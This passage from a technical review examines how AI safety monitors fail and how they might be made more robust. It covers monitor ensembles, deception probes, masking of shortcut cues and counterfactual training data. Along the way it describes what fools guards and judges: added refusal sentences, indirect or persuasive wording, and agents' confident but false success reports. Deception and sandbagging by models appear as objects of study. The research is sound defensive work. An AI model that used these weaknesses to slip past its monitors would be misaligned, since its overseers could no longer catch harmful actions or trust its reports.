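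Correlations between pairs of monitors may also understate how often a large group fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss half of the harm, and the misses of any two are independent, so any two both miss 25% of it. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0% to 25%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 leading models and finds that, on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, they all fail together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations suggest. There were almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong.

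Grouping monitors that have a low correlation with one another doesn't reliably catch what a single monitor misses. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine model lineages on code that contained deliberate flaws. Weak monitors often disagreed because they were wrong in different places. Combining monitors helped less when they were more skilled, and groups selected for low correlation did not beat the best single monitor on new data.

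### Rules and language models

Monitors that work in different ways can have nearly independent misses, even when they read the same text. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. One monitor was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models. The table compares two pairs of these monitors, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

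| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of this correlation, depending on the method, arises because some actions are hard for any language model to judge. The correlation between the rule list's misses and those of each of the four language models was close to zero.

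Adding the rule list to a larger group also helped more than adding another language model. When Yang counted referrals as misses, different groups of three language models caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions with the rule list added, and 0 to 13 more with the fourth language model added instead.

This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the rule list. Its developers tuned it on some of the test actions and added rules when others exposed gaps. On 87 harmful actions from a separate collection, which covered areas such as cloud services and databases, the list missed 53%. On those actions, pairs that included the list did better than pairs of language models in at most one of 12 comparisons. Yang also did not compare the pairs at the same false positive rate, so some of the extra catches may have come with extra false alarms. None of the test actions came from an attacker who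 knew the rules and was trying to avoid them.

A monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a group. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, again counting referrals as misses, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

The contrast with Karne's pairs suggests that monitors need to rely on different cues, not just receive different inputs. A guard and a probe can both react to blunt wording, but a rule that looks for a command to delete a database responds to the command itself, however politely the agent explains it.

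### Specialist probes

Specialized monitors may help when harm takes several distinct forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, exaggerating and concealing something, and tested them on ten datasets. Each probe learned from the same factual statements, placed after an instruction to be honest or to deceive in a particular way.

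| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialist for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 |

A single universal probe raised average AUROC by 0.032 over the generic probe, while matching a specialist probe to each dataset raised it by 0.108. The specialists' gains varied widely between datasets. On one set of lies told under pressure, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, and without that dataset the average gain would be about 0.084. On another dataset, where the generic probe already scored 0.984, the best specialist added 0.001.

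Choosing the best of many probes on the test data exaggerates the benefit, because one of them will do well by luck. To test for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and picked the best specialist probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% expected by chance, so luck does not explain the whole gain.

They also wrote new test data for each of the 16 types of deception, so that the matching probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 types but ranked among the top three probes for only eight. A developer worried about one type of deception may therefore do better with a probe for that type, but should test it against the other probes.

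Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialists but did not test this. If a developer ran all 16 probes and flagged an input when any of them did, keeping the total FPR at 1% would limit each probe to about 0.06%, assuming that their false alarms never coincided. In practice many would coincide, because some probes give very similar scores. Six had an average correlation of 0.85. That overlap makes it easier to keep the group's total FPR low, but it also means that those six probes catch much the same lies.

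Routing would avoid dividing up the false alarms, but the router would have to identify which type of deception might be present before any probe had detected it. If the router relied on a conspicuous cue, it could send a lie without that cue to the wrong specialist probe.

### Narrow and broad comparisons

The same trade-off appears when one monitor checks several parts of a response, as when Xu's monitors looked for leaked customer data by comparing two runs of the same request. The table sets the narrow comparison beside the broad one:

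| Comparison | Leaks missed in the requested detail | Leaks missed elsewhere | Clean traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested detail only | 0.3% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| Any difference | 0% | 9.6% | 75.7% |

The broad comparison raised so many false alarms because the assistant worded its answers differently each time. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally and flagged only 6% of clean traffic, but it caught only 40% of the leaks outside the requested detail.

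Xu explains the trade-off by treating the response as a set of separate parts, any of which might contain the leak or change harmlessly between runs. Flagging a difference in any checked part is the flag-if-any rule, with each part acting as a small monitor. Let P be the probability that a leak is in one of the checked parts, and B the probability that none of those parts changes harmlessly. Then

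FPR = 1 − B

recall = 1 − (1 − P) · B

The recall formula holds because the monitor misses a leak only if the leak is in an unchecked part and no checked part changes. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean traffic passed, is therefore ½ · (1 + P · B).

Now suppose the developer considers checking one more part, which contains the leak with probability p and changes harmlessly with probability q. P rises to P + p, but B falls to B · (1 − q), so balanced accuracy improves only if

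p · (1 − q) / q > P

A monitor that checks only the requested detail would have a balanced accuracy of 80% if that detail contained 60% of leaks and never changed harmlessly. Also checking a second part that contains another 10% of leaks would raise this to 81.5% if that part changed harmlessly in 10% of runs, but lower it to 78% if it did so in 20%. A developer with a 1% limit on false alarms could not add the second part in either case.

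The problem gets worse as responses get longer. If leaks are equally likely in each of 100 parts and every part has a 10% chance of changing harmlessly, the best strategy is to check nine or ten parts, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 51.7%. The calculation assumes that the parts change independently, so a real response could be easier or harder to check.

Checking more parts of a response is practical only if each part rarely changes for harmless reasons. Xu's narrow comparison had a low false positive rate because it checked a specific value, such as an address, and ignored the wording around it. A developer could extend this to other values in the response, but would have to know which ones might leak.

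## Does masking the conspicuous cue make a monitor use other evidence?

Masking a cue usually makes a monitor rely on it less. The monitor will use better evidence only if it can recognize the harm in some other way, or can learn to, and no other shortcut is easier.

Researchers mask cues in three ways. They can hide the cue in the training data, so the monitor has to learn from the remaining evidence. They can hide it in the inputs that a trained monitor judges. Or they can leave the input unchanged and switch off the parts of the network that respond to the cue.

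In the two-feature example, deleting the cue from the input or setting its weight to zero leaves the weight on the harm at 0.5, whereas hiding the cue in training raises that weight to 2.6. The table gives raw scores.

| Input | No masking | Cue hidden at judgement, or its weight switched off | Cue hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue present | 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Harmful, cue absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
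| Harmful, cue points to "harmless" | −4 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Harmless, cue points to "harmful" | 4 | −0.5 | −2.6 |

Both kinds of masking put the four inputs in the right order. However, a raw score of 0.5 becomes only 0.62 after σ, so with a threshold of 0.9 the classifier in the third column flags nothing. A lower threshold would solve this in the example. But in a real monitor, many other weak features also move the score, and a signal this small could get lost among them.

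The last column looks best because harm is the only other feature in the example. If the data contained a second shortcut, training could strengthen that shortcut instead.

### Masking during training

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, introduced a method for image classifiers that needs no list of cues:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way.
2. For each training image, compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the verdict.
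3. Black out the regions whose heat is more than two standard deviations above the image's average.
4. Train for one more pass through the data, using the masked images and small steps.

More passes or larger steps made the network forget what it had learned before. The table gives accuracy on two of the image tasks from the diversity experiments: classifying hair colour, where gender is the cue, and telling land birds from waterbirds, where the background is the cue.

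| Task | Worst combination, ordinary training | Worst combination, MaskTune | Average, ordinary training | Average, MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 47.2% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Birds | 80.8% | 86.4% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

The gain on hair colour is large, and MaskTune did much better than DivDis, which reached 55.0%. On the birds, correcting the dataset seems to have mattered more than masking. After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed pictures with several birds and fixed wrong labels, ordinary training reached 80.8% on the worst combination, compared with 60% in an earlier paper. Some of that difference may come from how the two teams trained their networks.

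MaskTune hides whichever feature the classifier used most, whether or not that feature is a shortcut. The paper proves that if training always picks the simplest model that fits, the model it finds after masking is at least as complex as the first. A model that switched to a second, slightly more complex shortcut would also satisfy this.

The method also needs a cue that is confined to part of the input. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect it to fail when the cue is a slight change to every pixel, and they left text to future work. The same problem would arise in a text guard that relies on bluntness as its cue, because bluntness can run through a whole request, leaving no single region to mask.

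Work on hate-speech classifiers offers an alternative for when the cue is a known word. These classifiers tend to flag any text that names a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", because such words are common in hateful posts. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared deleting 25 such terms from the data with penalizing the classifier for relying on them. The penalized loss is

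loss + α · Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the listed terms in a text. The quantity φ(w) measures how much a term contributes to the raw score. To estimate it, the researchers hide the term and record how far the score drops, then average the drop over many versions of the surrounding words. This averaging matters because the penalty mainly discourages an effect that the term has in any context. The term can still raise the score in combination with particular words, as in a sentence that calls a group backward.

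They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms, and assumed that none was hateful.

| Version | Recall on Gab | Precision on Gab | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Terms deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
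| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

Deleting the terms halved the false alarms but also lowered recall, because whether a post is hateful depends partly on who it is about. The strong penalty reduced false alarms just as much without lowering recall, but it lowered precision somewhat.

These figures are averages over ten training runs, and recall for the first two versions varied by about seven percentage points between runs. The advantage in recall also did not appear on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where recall was about 54% with or without the penalty and 57% with the terms deleted.

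The Gab experiment gives some direct evidence that the classifier relied more on other words after it was trained with the penalty. "Infection", "poisoned" and "rotting" were then among the 20 words that contributed most to a hateful verdict. "Infection" had risen more than 2,500 places, and the fall of 25 identity terms could account for at most 25 of those. These words fit the dehumanizing language that Kennedy and colleagues wanted the classifier to detect. But "stayed" and "ought" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" rising more than 5,600 places, so the classifier also gave more weight to some words with no obvious connection to hate.

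### Masking at the time of judgement

Language models that judge an agent's work tend to rely on its confident closing message, so an obvious remedy is to delete that message from the transcript the judge receives. Advani tried this on the customer-service tasks, and in another condition removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The table gives the judges' AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

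| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message deleted | All agent prose deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Deleting the closing message raised the average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.56. Each AUROC was calculated from about 200 transcripts, giving it a standard error of roughly 0.04, so much of the change could be chance. Even the best judge still scored far below the word-based classifier, which reached about 0.83 on new tasks.

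The closing message also cannot be the only reason the judges favoured false successes, because they rated false successes as more complete than honest failures in every condition, including the one without any agent prose. The tool calls may differ between the two groups. For example, agents that admit failure may have tried more things that visibly went wrong.

Even with a misleading message deleted, the judge still has to work out what the customer asked for and check it against the tool results. Xu's monitors did much better once told what to check, so masking alone may not be enough.

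Advani's word-based classifier performed almost as well after Advani removed its 30 most important words and word pairs, such as "successfully" and "refund of", and retrained it. On a random split of the transcripts, its AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.939. The 30 features had accounted for only 22% of the total importance, and it took about 140 features to account for half. Removing "successfully" also leaves in word pairs that contain it, such as "successfully updated".

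Training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924, compared with 0.932 for the whole transcript. The signal was therefore spread across the transcript.

A classifier that has many substitutes for a masked cue is not necessarily using better evidence. When transcripts are split at random, the test set includes tasks from the training set, so the substitutes may be words typical of those tasks. Removing the shortcut features from Fomin's classifier also barely changed it, and the gap on unfamiliar datasets remained.

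### Subtracting the effect of keywords

Instead of hiding words, a developer can estimate how much they contribute to the verdict and subtract that amount. Tasawong and colleagues did this for WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and scored the shuffled version too. The corrected score is

f(prompt) − α · λ · f(shuffled prompt)

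where f is the guard's raw score, λ depends on the share of the prompt's words associated with the chosen label, and α sets how much to subtract. They corrected for harmful-associated and safe-associated words separately. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| α | Recall, correcting for harmful words | Precision, correcting for harmful words | Recall, correcting for safe words | Precision, correcting for safe words |
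|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 94.8% | 66.1% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |

At full strength, the correction for harmful words raised precision by about six points but more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed, from 6.4% to 13.7%. The correction for safe words had the opposite effect. Moving WildGuard's threshold would also trade recall for precision, so these results don't show that it used the prompts' meaning any better. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 79.6% to at most 80.8%.

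The loss of recall is unsurprising. The shuffled version of a request for help with a bomb still contains the word "bomb", so subtracting the shuffled version's score removes real evidence along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction does not make a guard understand intent, and that developers should deal with shortcuts during training.

### Switching off components

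If a guard's network handles a cue partly separately from the harm, a developer can switch off the parts that respond to the cue. Feng and colleagues did this for the refusal sentences that make guards pass harmful responses. A language model consists of many small components, namely attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which transform the information at each token. The method leaves every existing weight fixed and gives each component a gate:

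output of a layer = Σ m · (contribution of each component)

where m is 1 if the component stays on and 0 if it goes off. The training then works as follows:

1. Collect about 300 cases in which adding a refusal sentence makes the guard pass a harmful response that it had flagged.
2. Collect 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals, with the guard's original verdicts.
3. Split the guard into two versions, one with gates m and the other with gates 1 − m, so that every component belongs to exactly one of them.
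4. Adjust the gates so that the first version reproduces the ordinary verdicts and the second reproduces the mistakes, with a penalty for putting many components in the second.
5. Permanently switch off the components in the second version and use the first as the guard.

A gate is either on or off, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore compute each gate from an adjustable number t. The gate is on when σ(t) exceeds 0.5, but training updates t as though the gate's value were σ(t).

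For guards that write out their reasoning, Feng and colleagues changed the method slightly. They compared two refusal sentences added to the same response, one that flipped the verdict and one that did not, so that the presence of a refusal alone would not distinguish the two cases.

The table shows the results on WildGuard's test set. The flip rate is again the share of harmful responses that a guard stops flagging when a refusal is added. The false positive rates are calculated from the recall and F1 that Feng and colleagues report.

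| Guard | Flip rate | Recall on unchanged responses | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67% → 72% | 2.1% → 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74% → 77% | 3.0% → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 78% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64% → 77% | 5.6% → 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 77% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
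| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 77% → 73% | 4.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81% → 82% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

After masking, the average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 barely changed (75.3% to 75.0%). The two Llama Guards' false positive rates more than doubled, which the average F1 does not show. A guard that flags more readily is also harder to flip, so part of their improvement may be unrelated to refusals. A refusal flipped 0.4% of Llama Guard 3 8B's verdicts after masking, fewer than the 4.3% that a neutral sentence had flipped before it.

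The evidence is better for Qwen3Guard 8B and GuardReasoner 8B. Qwen3Guard's flip rate fell to zero and GuardReasoner's fell by almost half, while false positives hardly changed for either.

The effect also carried over to cases the gates had not been trained on. All the training cases had the refusal at the start of the response, but the average flip rate for refusals at the end also fell, from 12.2% to 2.8%. On BeaverTails, a separate dataset, the average flip rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

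The effect of gating depends on which components are gated. With only WildGuard's attention heads gated, its flip rate was still 16.0%. Gating only neurons reduced the rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses.

This kind of masking works because a response counts as a flip only if the guard first flagged it and the refusal then changed its verdict. Switching off the guard's sensitivity to refusals restores the first verdict, but there is no reason to expect it to help with harm the guard never detected, such as the indirectly worded requests in Karne's tests.

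### Choosing directions for a deception probe

For activation probes, a similar approach is to train only on selected directions in the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-play scenarios using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the probes on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model plays a trader who hides insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm it. The third is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

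They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. For each one, they showed a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training responses, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 directions that received the highest rating twice and trained a new probe on those alone.

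The probe's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The confirmation test was uninformative because the original probe already scored 0.874, close to the best available result. Using fewer directions does not by itself explain the gains, since the 19 directions with the most variation did much worse on both the reports and sandbagging.

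Yoo and Skapars also used labelled examples from each test to search for the best directions. A probe restricted to these directions, but still trained only on role-play, reached 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. So the activations contained a contrast between honest and deceptive responses that was general enough to use on both tests, but the original probe had relied on directions that did not transfer. The language model's ratings recovered 78% of the possible gain on the reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

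This approach doesn't require a developer to name the cue in advance, an advantage over gates trained on refusal sentences. However, the results come from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the chosen directions encode what their descriptions suggest.

### When another shortcut takes over

Masking one cue can make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In one example, from ImageNet, many training pictures of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to test pictures of boxes raised a standard network's accuracy on them by 40 percentage points. The rise was 52 points for a network trained on pictures with altered textures so that it could not rely on texture.

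That comparison is weaker than it looks because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of boxes, so 12 points is a difference of six pictures. Across all kinds of picture, adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.3 points for the network with texture training and by 26.7 points for the other network.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains more clearly when masking one cue causes new errors. It uses a simplified linear model in which each cue has a strength. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right label and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, counting masked cues as zero. The verdict is right if the total is positive.

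Suppose a text guard gives harm itself a strength of 2, an alarming word 3 and blunt wording 1.5. The absence of a cue counts as evidence that a request is harmless. Harmful requests then get these totals:

| Harmful request | Nothing masked | Bluntness masked | Word masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and blunt wording | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Word, soft wording | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
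| No word, blunt wording | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| No word, soft wording | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Masking bluntness makes the guard miss harmful blunt requests that lack the word. It caught them before only because their bluntness made up for the missing word. Masking the word instead lets the guard catch every harmful request, because harm then outweighs bluntness, the one remaining cue.

Alavi proves that, in this model, masking more cues never makes the worst combination worse, and that the guard gets every combination right once harm is stronger than all the unmasked cues combined. A developer who can mask only a few cues should therefore start with the strongest.

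No cue gets stronger in this example, so the new errors come only from losing a cue that happened to indicate the right answer. In real training, hiding a strong cue can also reduce gradient starvation, which can help the monitor learn another shortcut as well as the harm.

Alavi tested the model on photographs of birds in which the background and a watermark both indicated the label. Alavi masked a cue by randomly changing it in the training pictures. Masking the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Masking both cues raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2%.

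Masking can reduce accuracy much more when more cues remain. In a task with eight artificial cues, masking four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

A developer's tests can also miss individual cues when there are several. With eight cues in the pictures, changing one rarely flipped a verdict because the others outweighed it. A search that counted flipped verdicts found no cues in three of five runs, while a search that measured changes in the score found all eight. A developer who replaces an alarming word and sees the same verdict should therefore check whether the score changed.

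A test may show that a monitor no longer relies on the masked cue without showing what it uses instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that tests of these remedies mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcut. They do not establish that it now uses meaningful features.

### Hiding the cue without hiding the harm

Masking can teach a monitor a misleading cue if it removes the harmful content but keeps the harmful label. If a developer blanks out "malware" in the request "Write malware", only "Write" remains, still labeled "harmful". A monitor trained on many such examples could learn to associate commands with harm, a pattern already present in WildGuard's training data.

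Alavi measured this risk by pasting the wrong kind of bird into some training pictures while keeping their labels. When only the background was masked, doing this to 5% of the pictures reduced accuracy on the worst combination from 93.4% to 63.4%. Masking the watermark as well made the classifier less fragile, because no other shortcut remained.

A system can sometimes find the cue automatically, but hiding it cleanly is harder. Alavi's system compares pictures that a classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with those it gets right confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the cue, such as a forest background, and the system tests each one by editing pictures and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination with the benchmark's own exact edits and with an AI image editor.

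| Task | Ordinary training | Exact edits | AI-generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, one cue | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Birds, two cues | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Cars, two cues | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

The system identified the right cues in all three tasks, so Alavi blames the editor for most of the difference. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the system's checks had changed the background.

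Alavi's system searches for kinds of rewriting to use in training, but in one test on text this search was of little use. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the test set was designed to expose shortcuts. Accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training, 62.8% with the kinds of rewriting the system selected, and 64.7% with all 12 available kinds.

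## Can better training data stop a monitor from relying on one cue?

Better training data can greatly reduce a text guard's reliance on a cue that its developer knows about. The cue has to appear in both harmful and harmless examples, because a style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. Each new batch of examples also has its own style, so a batch that removes one shortcut can create another.

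### Every style under both labels

In the two-feature example, the classifier relied on the cue because the cue and the harm always agreed in training. Suppose the developer adds the missing combinations, so that the data contain equal numbers of harmful inputs (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and harmless inputs (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Training then goes as follows:

1. Both weights start at zero, so all four inputs have the same slope.
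2. The harmful input (3, 1) pushes w₁ up and (−3, 1) pushes it down by the same amount. The two harmless inputs also cancel out.
3. All four inputs push w₂ up.
4. The weight on the cue therefore stays at zero, while w₂ grows as fast as it did when the developer hid the cue. After the same number of steps it reaches 2.6, and the classifier gets all four inputs right.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this approach to language tasks in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). People revised existing examples just enough to change the correct label. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 69% right, so that sentence contained strong cues. Revising the first sentence pairs the same second sentence with two different labels.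 Adding the revised pairs to the training data lowered this classifier's accuracy to 44%.

The table shows results for a classifier that read both sentences.

| Training data | Original test pairs | Revised test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

A model trained on 8,300 mixed examples did better on the revised pairs than one trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the editors' style, since the same kind of editing produced the training and test revisions. Training on the mixed data also led to scores about four points lower on the original pairs.

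### Rewording harmful and harmless requests

Karne applied the idea to Qwen3Guard, using the 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording. The training set contained 450 of the requests and the test set contained the other 197, with all versions of a request in the same set. Karne fine-tuned the guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, ran each version three times, and reset every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts.

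The guard was tested on 105 indirect requests that Gemma answers, and recall in the table is the share it caught. The next two columns give false alarms on harmless chat prompts with indirect wording and on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. The last column is average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Recall | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on other sets |
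|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original harmful requests | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original requests, OR-Bench negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Three wordings, harmful side only | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three wordings, both sides | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both sides, OR-Bench negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both sides, matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

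Training on the harmful requests in their original wording, alongside ordinary chat prompts, raised recall from 24% to 42%. It also made the guard much more likely to flag a prompt for containing alarming words. Few ordinary chat prompts contain such words, so nearly all the training prompts that did were harmful.

Training the guard on all three wordings of each harmful request raised recall to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. All the indirect prompts in its reworded training data were harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm.

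Karne then replaced the ordinary chat prompts with 450 harmless prompts in three wordings each. False alarms on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed high at 89%.

Loosening the threshold could not have produced this gain. Even when Karne let the original guard flag 10% of ordinary chat, the guard caught only 68% of the indirect requests. But a rewriting model produced both the training and test versions from the same instructions, so the retrained guard's 89% partly reflects training on the same kind of indirect wording that appeared in the test.

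The benefit was much smaller on the 24 other sets, 21 of which are variants of a single benchmark. Retraining with three wordings on both sides raised average recall from 44% to 55%. Without retraining, the guard reached 53% when Karne let it flag 2% of ordinary chat instead of 1%, and at that setting it flagged only 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. On these sets, retraining raised recall about as much as allowing one more false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts.

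### Why ordinary hard negatives backfired

The usual way to reduce false alarms triggered by alarming words is to add hard negatives, which are safe requests that sound harmful, to the training data. Karne added 1,350 of these from OR-Bench to the original harmful requests, and recall fell from 42% to 4%, far below the unmodified guard's 24%.

Karne attributes the collapse to the style of the OR-Bench prompts, which are indirect, touch on harmful subjects and are all labeled safe. Only 14 of the 647 original harmful requests were indirect, so the 450 used for training would include about ten. Karne repeated each harmful request six times to balance the two sides, which makes about 60 indirect harmful examples against 1,350 indirect safe ones. A guard that treated indirect wording as a sign of safety would classify about 96% of these indirect examples correctly.

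The same hard negatives did not visibly reduce recall on the indirect test requests when the training data included three wordings for both harmful and harmless requests. Recall was 91%, since the data now included hundreds of indirect harmful examples that did not fit the shortcut. But on harmful requests that used persuasion, such as a claimed endorsement by an expert, recall fell from 36% to 4%, below the 8% that the guard caught before this training. The reworded requests had helped the guard detect one kind of indirect harmful request, but the hard negatives apparently led it to classify another kind as harmless.

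This explanation fits the results well, but Karne did not test it by rewriting the OR-Bench prompts in blunt wording. Some of those prompts may also be harmful despite their labels.

### Matched negatives

Karne's alternative was to treat alarming words the same way as indirectness. A language model wrote 450 safe requests that contain such words, each in three wordings. After Karne added these to the harmless side of the training data, false alarms on XSTest fell from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 new requests instead of 450 brought no further improvement.

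A distillation term reduced the false alarms to 4.8%. It discourages the fine-tuned guard from changing the untouched guard's verdicts on harmless training examples. For each of those examples, the loss is

−ln p(correct verdict) + w · Σ sₖ · ln(sₖ / tₖ)

where the sum runs over Qwen3Guard's three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. The fine-tuned guard gives verdict k the probability sₖ, the untouched guard gives it tₖ, and w sets the strength of the term. The sum is zero when the two guards agree exactly. Changing w from 0.3 to 10 made little difference. The uncertainty ranges for 6.8% and 4.8% overlap, so how much the term adds on Qwen3Guard is unclear.

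Matched negatives can't replace ordinary harmless examples. When Karne used them as the only harmless training data, false alarms on XSTest nearly disappeared, but recall fell to 40%. The guard had not been trained on ordinary chat and gave 7% to 11% of it scores near 1. Flagging only 1% of chat required raising the threshold to 0.9995, and many harmful requests scored below that.

The final version still had drawbacks. It caught 23% of the persuasion requests, down from 36% without the matched negatives and distillation, and it flagged 12 times as many XSTest prompts as the untouched guard.

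Karne repeated the main steps on Llama Guard 3 with similar results but more false alarms:

| Training data for Llama Guard 3 | Recall | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Original harmful requests | 41% | 0.1% | 37.3% |
| Three wordings, harmful side only | 99% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Three wordings, both sides | 91% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
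| Both sides, matched negatives and distillation | 90% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

### Trigger words in prompt-injection filters

Developers of prompt-injection filters had already tried to generate hard negatives automatically. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) introduced both a training method and NotInject, the test set of harmless prompts with trigger words. To build NotInject, they ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. After a language model and three people filtered the list, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words.

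Their training method finds trigger words by testing the filter itself:

1. Train a filter on ordinary data.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags is a likely shortcut.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts that contain random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these prompts to the data and train a new filter from scratch.

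The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the filters classified correctly.

| Training | NotInject | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in more formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With the generated harmless prompts too | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Training on attacks in new formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, helped the filter catch more attacks but also made it more likely to flag text for containing trigger words. Adding the generated prompts reversed this increase in flagging without reducing the share of attacks caught. A standard method for reducing shortcuts scored nearly as high on NotInject, at 86.7%, but caught only 65.5% of attacks.

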